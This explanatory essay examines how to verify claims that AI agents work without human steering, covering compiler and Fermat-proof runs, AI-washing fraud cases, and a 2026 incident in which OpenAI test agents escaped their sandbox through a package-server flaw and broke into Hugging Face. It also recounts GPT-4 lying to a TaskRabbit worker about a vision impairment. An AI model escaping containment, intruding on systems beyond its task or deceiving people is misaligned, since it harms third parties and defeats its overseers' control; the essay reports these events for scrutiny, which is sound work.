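# Are AI agents' reported feats really unaided? How to verify claims of autonomy

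## What an autonomous run is and where people can enter it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, see the results and continue towards a goal. AI companies report that their agents write large programs, prove theorems and break into computer systems with little or no human help. Such a report is an autonomy claim, which states that an agent reached a result without people steering it, or with only a stated amount of steering. Many observers suspect that staff guided the agents, or that the reports leave out what people did.

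A typical claim of autonomy comes from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), which described an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sixteen Claude agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C (a compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run). They worked "without active human intervention" through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. InfoQ soon qualified the claim with the word "Almost" in its headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). A more critical article, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, called any claim of "autonomous" work dubious because Carlini had put so much effort into the tests and feedback systems around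 the agents.

The people in that exchange agree on the facts but disagree about which ones count against the word "autonomous". Settling that requires breaking a run into its parts.

### The parts of a run

A model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. The code around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to work in. On each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model replies with, for example, a command to run a test. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the history. The loop repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or the budget runs out. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

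A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from its first instruction to its last action. It usually takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the run so that nobody has to check every command for possible damage to the rest of the system. The transcript records the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, and the tool calls and their results. It does not prove that the agent succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Even a perfect transcript leaves out a good deal of the human work, which happens before the first instruction or after the last action.

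### Setup: before the first instruction

One run has an unusually full public record of what people did. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) claims that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days. People entered the run at most of the points where they can. The first of these points fall under setup, which covers what people decide before a run begins.

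A person chooses the task, and that choice affects how likely the agents are to succeed. Anthropic's staff picked Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995 and later authors had written up in a simplified form, so the agents had a route to follow. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) gave Claude a theorem in financial mathematics to formalize in Isabelle, another proof-checking system. Traytel's stated reasons were that the paper was recent, its proof was short, and working on a barely familiar subject would remove the urge to check in every hour.

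People then write the instructions, which vary greatly in length. Traytel's prompt was roughly one sentence with a link to the paper. In the Fermat run, the only Lean people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal theorem. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) load a file of methodological rules at the start of every session, and the researcher adds a question, evaluation criteria and notes on approaches already tried. Instructions can determine nearly everything about how an agent behaves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people write configuration files that fix an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the result to "a programmable persona". An agent's opinions can therefore come from its owner even if the owner never sends it a message.

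The choice of harness can determine whether a run succeeds. Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. The effort recovered after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements from which agents can see what to attempt next. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* stresses that the recovery was not due to a better model. By November, according to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. That team was far larger and ran a newer model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the August harness contributed.

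Carlini made simpler changes to his harness. Long test reports took up too much of the model's working memory, so he wrote test runners that print a few summary lines and send the details to separate files. The agents would also spend hours running tests without making progress, so he added a fast mode that runs a 1 percent sample of them.

Finally, people can contribute to a run through the files the agent starts from. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the Fermat proof relies on Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, and includes 106 files adapted from two earlier human-led projects. Because the content of those files came from people, it hardly matters for an autonomy claim whether a person or an agent copied them in. The agents also started with material from Claude's own failed attempts, which supplied about 7%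 of the proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

### Steering: while the agent works

Steering is human input during a run that changes what the agent does next. The simplest form is a message, and Anthropic quotes two from the Fermat run, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Both set priorities without offering a proof idea, which is still useful help in a project of some 30,000 theorems. The timeline also mentions a human reviewer's remark about which of Barry Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, but Claude took it up about five hours after that part of the proof was finished. A comment on finished work counts as steering only if it changes the work that follows, though it is human input either way.

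Encouragement is hard to classify. Over three weeks and more than 100,000 lines, Traytel sent "numerous encouragements to keep going" and occasional suggestions to search the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of existing Isabelle proofs, before formalizing a new concept. The suggestions are steering under any definition. The encouragements contain no mathematics, but an agent that stops and needs a person to judge that the job is unfinished has not worked for three weeks by itself.

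People often intervene when agents are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents used by the company's own researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a later OpenAI finding that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Working researchers have no reason to hold back a useful hint, so these figures measure how often people stepped in, not how often the agents would have failed without them.

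Approvals are a less visible form of steering. In Zimmer and colleagues' workflow, the agent asks clarifying questions, writes a plan and waits for the researcher to approve or refine it. The part they call autonomous begins only after that. A simple "yes" adds little, but a refined plan may contain the idea that makes the project work, and someone who measures the run from the approval onward will not count that contribution.

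A person can stop an agent, read what went wrong and restart it with better instructions. Strictly, this begins a new run, and the new instructions are part of its setup. But if the published account treats all the runs as one achievement, the person has steered it by restarting the agent. Some restarts don't involve this kind of correction. Traytel's stronger model worked until it had used up its token allowance, and a second model then took over from the first model's notes and plans.

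### Selection: after the last action

Selection covers people's decisions, after runs end, about which results to keep, repair, publish or call a success. Choosing among runs matters most, and the next part gives an example. A choice counts as selection only if a person makes it. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the engineer behind a web browser that thousands of parallel agents built at the coding company Cursor. If a harness of that kind discards bad attempts by a fixed rule, the discarding is part of the run rather than selection.

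People can also enter after the run, by repairing its output. After the Fermat run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and assembled them into a single Lean project. This only checked the proof, so it doesn't change who wrote it. If the build had failed and an engineer had fixed it, the published proof would have been partly human. The same distinction applies to later maintenance. One upgrade of Lean and Mathlib forced individual repairs to 5,672 of the proof files, and a careful claim of autonomy would include who or what made them.

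Finally, someone writes the public account and decides what counts as a success. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the post drew more than six million views. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, but a person has to judge whether a browser "kind of works", usually after seeing the result.

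### One success in fifty runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at some task in 5% of its runs. A company tries it 50 times, touches nothing while the agent works, and publishes a run that succeeded. If the runs are independent, each fails with probability 0.95, and all 50 fail with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 1 - 0.077 \approx 0.92$$

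So the company has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success it can show. On average, it will get two or three successes and 47 or 48 failures. A company that ran an agent with a 92% success rate just once would have the same chance of a success to publish. A reader who sees only the successful transcript cannot tell which agent produced it, even though the first agent fails 19 times out of 20.

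In Anthropic's guide, pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For the agent with a 5% success rate, pass@50 is about 92%, while pass^2, the chance that both of two attempts succeed, is 0.25%.

No one steered the published run in this example, so it supports the claim that an agent did the task alone, but not that the agent can do so reliably. The weaker claim is enough for some purposes, since a theorem needs only one correct proof and an attacker may need only one way in. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the task is beyond the agent, or if every run fails for the same reason, making 50 attempts raises the chance of success much less than the formula implies. Readers need to know the total number of runs, including failures.

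### Three accusations that need different evidence

Critics of autonomy claims often treat three different charges as one: that a person secretly operated the system, that people gave real help that the account omits, and that the account is accurate but misleading.

A hidden operator is someone who produced the actions that the account credits to the agent. To show that there was one, a critic needs evidence of where the actions came from, such as commands in the sandbox that match no output of the model. Timing can help when no other evidence is available. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) relies on the fact that Moltbook agents wake on a regular schedule, while a person can prompt one at any moment and so make its posting irregular. The method divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean, and a value below 0.5 indicates regular, automated posting. It leaves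 out comments, since an agent replying to others will be irregular anyway. The result is decent evidence about whether a person prompted the agent, but it doesn't show what the owner did during setup, because an agent whose owner wrote all its opinions into a file will still post on schedule.

A run can be genuine even if the agent had help that the published account leaves out. That help could be a hint in the instructions, a half-finished solution among the starting files, a correction during the run, or a repair before release. Investigators can look for it by comparing the full transcript and starting files with the published account, and the agent's final output with the published result. People who were present can also testify. The transcript of a successful run will not show the runs that failed.

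A critic can call an account misleading without alleging a leak, by accepting every fact and objecting to the impression they give. In the compiler dispute, for example, the critic accepts that nobody wrote the compiler alongside the agents but objects that the word "autonomous" hides the work on their environment. Headlines can mislead in the same way on a smaller scale. Tuquero (2026) is titled *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, but it reports that OpenAI had set the test and reduced the safety guardrails before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In such cases, a critic needs the missing context, meaning the setup, the number of runs and the standard of success.

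Each charge has to be checked separately. A complete and authentic transcript would refute the claim of a hidden operator, but it would not show whether the run was the best of 50. Similarly, a critic who documents months of work on a harness has not shown that anyone typed a command during the run.

### Autonomous from when, and for which decisions

People choose the task and publish the result in all these cases, so "autonomous" only makes sense if we specify from which moment, and for which decisions, the agent acted on its own. Researchers have graded automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels used for self-driving cars. Zimmer and colleagues propose five levels for research in mathematics and machine learning.

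| Level | Role of the AI | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers specific questions | Asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code and text without running it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out a described task and iterates | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Runs a loop of experiments under a research plan | Steers and audits |

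Zimmer and colleagues call periodic human review and course correction an integral part of Level 4, the top level. They also report a session of more than 20 hours "without human intervention". These statements are consistent because the session was part of a project whose direction a researcher sets and revises.

Which decisions an AI makes is a separate question from how long it runs unaided. On the scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, an AI at L4 plans and executes within goals that people define, and an AI at L5, the highest level, also identifies the research goals. Nine of the model's core contributors rated 11 kinds of work on this scale. Their ratings placed running experiments and deployment at L4, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at L2. These are a small team's ratings of its own workflow, but they show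 why a single label for a whole project is not very informative.

This kind of autonomy is also partly a setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make the same model ask permission at every step or never. So a week-long run without interruption shows that somebody configured the agent not to ask, but it doesn't show how good the result was or how often the agent succeeds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores are not enough and that tests of autonomy should measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

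The Fermat claim becomes longer but easier to check when it states where the run began and ended. From 7 August 2026, when the successful run began, until the platform marked the theorem proved on 17 August, people wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the goal, though they occasionally set priorities. Before the run, they had chosen the theorem and replaced a failed harness. A human-AI interaction card, a short published record of which steps came from people and which from the AI, presents this kind of information in a standard form. Carlini's claim can be stated the same way: nobody helped the 16 agents write the compiler once they had started, but a person had designed the tests they used to measure their progress.

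## The case that people are steering the agents

Most of what the public knows about the Fermat and compiler runs comes from Anthropic, which sells access to the models behind them. Sceptics have reasons to doubt such accounts from any company. Firms have passed off hidden human work as automation before, in one alleged case for about three years. A company that appears to have capable agents gains money and attention. Nobody outside the company can watch a run, so an employee could type a command or supply a decisive hint without the public finding out. Sceptics conclude that human steering is a more likely explanation for an impressive run than an agent working alone, until the developer proves otherwise. Some observers reasoned this way when they called the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face a marketing stunt.

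### Contract workers behind the software

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold a product called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that Presto's own version of the product relied on workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India. Software turned the customer's speech into text for the workers, who entered the order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. At first, this version could not process any order without the workers. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

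Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates covered only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed by a contractor in the Philippines counted as free of intervention. In January 2023 an executive objected that the company was quoting its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto changed its disclosures only after it learned of the investigation, and it took several attempts. In November 2023 it stated that over 70% of orders required a human agent. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few pilot locations, and that at the large majority of other locations every order required one.

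Presto settled without admitting or denying these findings. If they are right, they support the charge of a hidden operator. The "non-intervention" rate also supports the charge of a misleading account, because it measured something real under a name that investors would misread. An autonomy claim could mislead in the same way if "no human intervention" meant only that the project's lead researcher didn't intervene, while contractors or other staff did.

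The allegations against Nate, a shopping app, are more serious because they include staged demonstrations. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could complete purchases "without human intervention". The SEC (2025) alleges in a civil complaint that he raised over $42 million with such statements while contract workers placed the orders by hand. In February 2020 an investor's employee asked how often a human had to intervene. Saniger answered with success rates of 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the app's target customers. According to the complaint, people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time, and in June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

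Before that investor put in money, its employee bought something through the Nate app and came away thinking it worked as described. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during product demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Most employees didn't know the state of the technology either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which brought criminal charges in April 2025, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a "trade secret". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly made the purchases.

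If the allegations are true, Nate is the clearest example of a hidden operator. It also shows that a hands-on trial proves little when the work happens on the company's side and the company knows who is testing. Saniger allegedly told another investor that an average order took 10 seconds, but according to the complaint, manual processing took much longer. An investor might have exposed the scheme by timing a batch of purchases made from email addresses the company didn't recognize.

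No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described the criminal and civil cases as in their early stages in its client note *The First Real Test* (June 2026). In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. The firm considers it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

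### Demonstrations and stories that lost the prompts

People still cite two incidents from 2023 in arguments about autonomy, though both involve models much weaker than today's agents and are now mainly of historical interest.

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, as the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported. Some prompts included help that viewers couldn't see. In the video, a person squeezes a rubber duck and Gemini works out what it is made of, but someone had typed an explanation that the duck squeaks when squeezed. Gemini also appears to invent a geography game, but the prompt had laid out the rules, and the user had then given examples of a correct and an incorrect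 answer.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the company by saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" and that it had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Google had also published many of the prompts on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) reproduces one in which the model receives three photographs of hand gestures and the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." The model answers that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors.

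The model wrote its own answers in the Gemini case, so the case doesn't support the charge of a hidden operator. If you judge the video alone, it does support the charge that an account left out real help. If you also count the blog post, Google disclosed the help, and the fair complaint is that the video misled people who saw nothing else. The video had 1.6 million views by the time of the BBC's article.

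In the other incident, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, found a human worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran the test to study whether the model could act autonomously. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post about ARC's six-page record of the test, gives a longer account in which people did more.

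According to the post, ARC gave GPT-4 the details of a debit card with a $250 balance and asked it to get a person to open an account at 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. The model succeeded, and the worker never asked if it was a robot. When the model tried to check the login, it faced two more CAPTCHAs. In the blogger's reading, an ARC staff member then overrode the model's reasoning and pushed it to go back to the worker. The worker made the joke about a robot that led to the famous lie only after this. The login page timed out before the model could use the last solution, so the extended attempt failed.

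This supports the charge that people leave out human help, but mostly against those who retold the story, since the blogger found the details in a file on ARC's own site. The post gives no reason to think that a person wrote the lie. It is also a single, openly partisan reading that cites the opinions of two chatbots, so its claim that a staff member "overrode" the model deserves some caution. Even so, the episode shows how an account of autonomy can become exaggerated without a company trying to deceive anyone. People retelling it may leave out the researcher who told the AI to try again, because "AI lies to a human to get past a CAPTCHA" is a better story.

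### What companies gain from looking capable

The financial incentive is easy to document in the start-up cases. Investors put about $55.5 million into the merger that took Presto public, and another $9.5 million in May 2023, while Presto had not corrected its misleading statements. The SEC alleges that Saniger sold $3 million of his own Nate shares. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, compete for much larger sums and for reputation. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI when it released the Gemini video.

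A frontier lab has also withheld a fact that affects how its results should be read. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI, the research group that made the benchmark, barred Epoch from revealing the funding until the day of the announcement. Epoch's associate director said that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material, and that Epoch had kept back a separate set of problems to test the model independently.

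The FrontierMath case supports the charge that the account of o3's result was misleading, because readers needed to know who had funded the benchmark and who had access to it to judge the score. Nobody has suggested that a person typed o3's answers.

Incentives explain selective or flattering reporting better than they explain a hidden operator. A company that wants its agent to look good can publish only its best run, pick a task that suits the agent, or describe a heavily prepared run in generous terms, all without an employee typing commands and lying about it afterwards. Staff can also prompt a model openly during showcase work, as OpenAI's did in First Proof, a challenge made up of math research problems. Using a hidden operator is a far riskier way to achieve the same effect, and a lab with a reasonably capable model has little need of one. Presto and Nate, by contrast, turned to human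 workers because their software could not do the job.

The argument from incentives is therefore a good reason to ask how many runs there were and what the instructions said, but a much weaker reason to believe that a person was secretly controlling the agent.

### From precedents to a particular run

Precedents affect how likely a reader should think deception is before looking at the evidence for a particular run, but they can't replace that evidence. The two cases above that concern a frontier lab's own conduct, the Gemini video and FrontierMath, involved no hidden operator. Quinn Emanuel's survey of SEC cases against companies that lied about their technology, from the blood-testing company Theranos to Nate, includes no frontier lab. This is only weak reassurance, because the survey covers cases that a regulator brought, and undiscovered deception never becomes a case. By the SEC's account,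 Saniger had been misleading investors for about three years before a news article cast doubt on Nate's technology in June 2022.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the precedents can do. Let H be the hypothesis that a hidden operator did the work in some lab's demonstration, and suppose that Presto and Nate have persuaded a reader to give it a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. A polished demonstration barely changes these odds, because it would look polished either way. Now suppose that outsiders try the released model on similar tasks and get similar results (E). Say this would happen 90% of the time if the demonstration was genuine and 10% of the time if a person had done the work:

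$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{81}$$

If the outsiders succeed, a reader who put the probability of a hidden operator at 10% should lower it to about 1.2%, and a more suspicious reader who started at 30% should lower it to about 4.5%. If they fail, the first reader's 10% rises to 50%, although outsiders would also fail if the lab had published its one lucky run. These inputs are invented, but with any plausible numbers, the outside test affects the estimate more than whether the reader starts out trusting or fairly suspicious.

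Whether hidden workers could explain a feat also depends on the task. Presto and Nate could use contract workers because ordinary people can enter a restaurant order or fill in a checkout form. The Fermat proof's 29,511 theorems in 11 days come to nearly two a minute, day and night, and even after subtracting the material that the agents started with, no hidden team could have typed that much in the time. A sceptic can reply that the 11 days are also Anthropic's figure, and that people might have begun much earlier. But then Anthropic would have had to secretly assemble specialists who finished the proof and let it be credited to a machine.

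A hidden operator is more plausible when an expert could do the task in an afternoon and few people see the run, as with breaking into a single badly protected computer. For long runs, undisclosed steering is a more realistic worry than an undisclosed operator. Nobody could secretly write 30,000 theorems during the run, but someone could type a useful hint about how to approach a hard step in a few seconds.

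### What exposure would cost

A company considering faking a run has to weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught. US authorities already treat false claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI washing", as ordinary fraud or deceptive marketing. Outcomes vary widely in Quinn Emanuel's survey of cases. The survey includes Nikola, a truck maker with no connection to AI, because that case also involved a staged demonstration.

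| Case | Claim at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola | A video seemed to show a prototype truck driving, but it was rolling downhill | $125 million penalty for the company; prosecutors indicted the founder, who received a presidential pardon in 2025 |
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Two investment advisers advertised AI capabilities they did not have | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
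| Kubient | An advertising company reported test results for its AI fraud detector without real data behind them | The former chief executive pleaded guilty; sentence of a year and a day in prison |
| Presto | Its software eliminated human order taking | Order to stop violations, with no fine |
| Nate | Its app made purchases without human intervention | Not guilty plea; the founder faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts |

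White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* notes that the last two cases involve many similar facts, yet the SEC settled with Presto on the basis of negligence, while four months later Saniger faced civil and criminal fraud charges. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, confirms that Presto paid no civil penalty. But the SEC considered Presto's financial condition when it accepted the settlement, so a wealthy lab shouldn't expect the same treatment.

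A privately held company can be liable. The SEC's case summary, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), describes Nate as a privately held start-up and cites a law that covers statements made to private investors. Customers also have some protection. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses.

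These rules deter outright lies better than misleading impressions. Emails and server records can disprove in court the claim that "no human touched the system during the run," but "largely autonomously" is much harder to disprove. Fleischaker writes that the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, does object to demonstrations that imply performance the AI can't consistently deliver. An advertisement built on one success out of 50 runs would fit that description. However, the division's decisions don't have the force of law.

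Another risk for the company is that its staff will talk. To hide a human operator, a large lab would need everyone who ran the harness, read the transcripts or wrote the announcement to keep quiet. Past cases suggest that insiders do leave evidence, though they don't always take it outside the company. At Presto, several senior executives raised concerns in internal messages, and the public learned of them through the SEC. In the FrontierMath affair, a contractor for Epoch AI brought the undisclosed funding to wider attention by posting a complaint on the online forum LessWrong. This check is weaker when a company keeps secrets from its own staff, as Saniger allegedly did when he told his automation engineers not to report on the AI's progress to other employees.

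Competitors and customers can also test a model once it is on sale. If a lab had faked a demonstration, paying users would soon find that they could not get anything close to it. Being on sale doesn't by itself prove that a product works unaided, because Nate and Presto both had real customers while people did the work out of sight. But the check is stronger for a general AI model, because no call center could write thousands of lines of working code for each of many customers within minutes. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, outsiders can run it on their own computers with no company staff involved.

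Competitors can't test a lab's claims about a model it hasn't released. Google published its Gemini video before anyone outside the company could try Gemini Ultra, the strongest version, which it didn't plan to release until the following year. When a lab credits a feat to an internal model, the main deterrents to a false claim are the law and the chance that an employee will talk.

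## The case that the agents acted alone, tested on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal model, so outsiders can't test its account by trying to repeat the attack. However, there is more outside evidence about this incident than about most claims of autonomy. Hugging Face had its own records and described the attack before it knew who was behind it, and three outside investigators later studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. This evidence makes it very unlikely that people directed the attack, but it is less conclusive about whether an employee ever sent one of the agents a message.

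### From the test to the admission

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with attacks. It kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them install software through an internal server that held copies of public packages.

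On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after dealing with an earlier compromise of that server, then launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them found a new flaw in the server and used it to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

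Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in.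 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realized both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Many early reports accepted the company's explanation that the agents had pursued a narrow goal too far. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, called the attack a case of misspecified goals and compared AIs to a genie that grants exactly what you ask for.

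### Managed publicity or a directed attack

Other people thought the incident was a marketing stunt by OpenAI. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, wrote that most people in the commentary he had read took this view, though that is one blogger's impression and not a survey. "Stunt" could mean either that OpenAI turned a real accident into good publicity or that people directed the attack and then gave the agents the credit.

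The two critics quoted by name in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* objected to the publicity, but neither suggested that a person had carried out the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said the announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at Box, a cloud storage company, wrote that "the PR spin is a little too clean". In her view, OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote open collaboration. Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness, a complaint that makes sense only if the agents really were out of control. He said OpenAI had reduced the guardrails, used a leaky sandbox and failed to watch the agents closely enough to stop them.

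OpenAI did manage the publicity. It titled its admission "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and ended it with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated. The post also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. OpenAI later said the team had discovered an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and learned of the connection to Hugging Face only when the two companies compared their findings. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

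None of this is evidence about who chose the target or gave the orders. The blog post *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* expresses sympathy for people who find the story hard to believe, given how AI's boosters talk, but describes Hugging Face's account as cogent and the attack as worth taking seriously.

If people directed the attack, one possibility is that the two companies staged it together. Alderson finds this implausible because Hugging Face published its report five days before OpenAI's and didn't name OpenAI. He also notes that Hugging Face called open models essential to its investigation, a strange message for a joint campaign with a company that sells closed ones. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its work. Staging the attack would also have meant filing a false report with law enforcement.

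The match between the two companies' records counts against the possibility that OpenAI claimed someone else's attack as its own. Besides the credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI found. This detail comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could easily have contradicted it.

Someone at OpenAI could still have directed the agents without Hugging Face's knowledge. Alderson's point about the five-day gap doesn't rule this out, because Hugging Face could have been an honest victim of a human attacker. The usual reply is that OpenAI had too much to lose. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was bringing charges against the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In the week of the admission, Straight Arrow reported, a bill introduced by two members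 of Congress proposed requiring companies that build the strongest AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI didn't act as if it was enjoying the publicity either. According to Fortune (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident at a round table two days after the admission.

These consequences make it hard to believe that OpenAI attacked another company for attention. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have admitted it if a person had directed the agents. Hutchins pointed out that the crime lies in *knowingly* hacking a website. If an employee had deliberately sent agents into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have faced far more legal trouble than it did from an accident, and it would have had a strong reason to say that the agents chose the target themselves. Settling whether anyone directed the agents requires records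 of the runs.

### What Hugging Face's logs could show

Hugging Face's first report is valuable because it predates OpenAI's admission. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was already describing a shift to AI-led hacking on 20 July, the day before the admission, so the word "autonomous" did not originate in OpenAI's publicity. But Hugging Face had its own motive to describe the attack this way, since falling victim to a new kind of attacker is less embarrassing than an ordinary breach. The reliability of its description depends on what its logs contained.

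The agents worked from a sandbox they had taken over from a customer of another cloud company. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and compared them with its own platform's logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, including the hours when a person would sleep.

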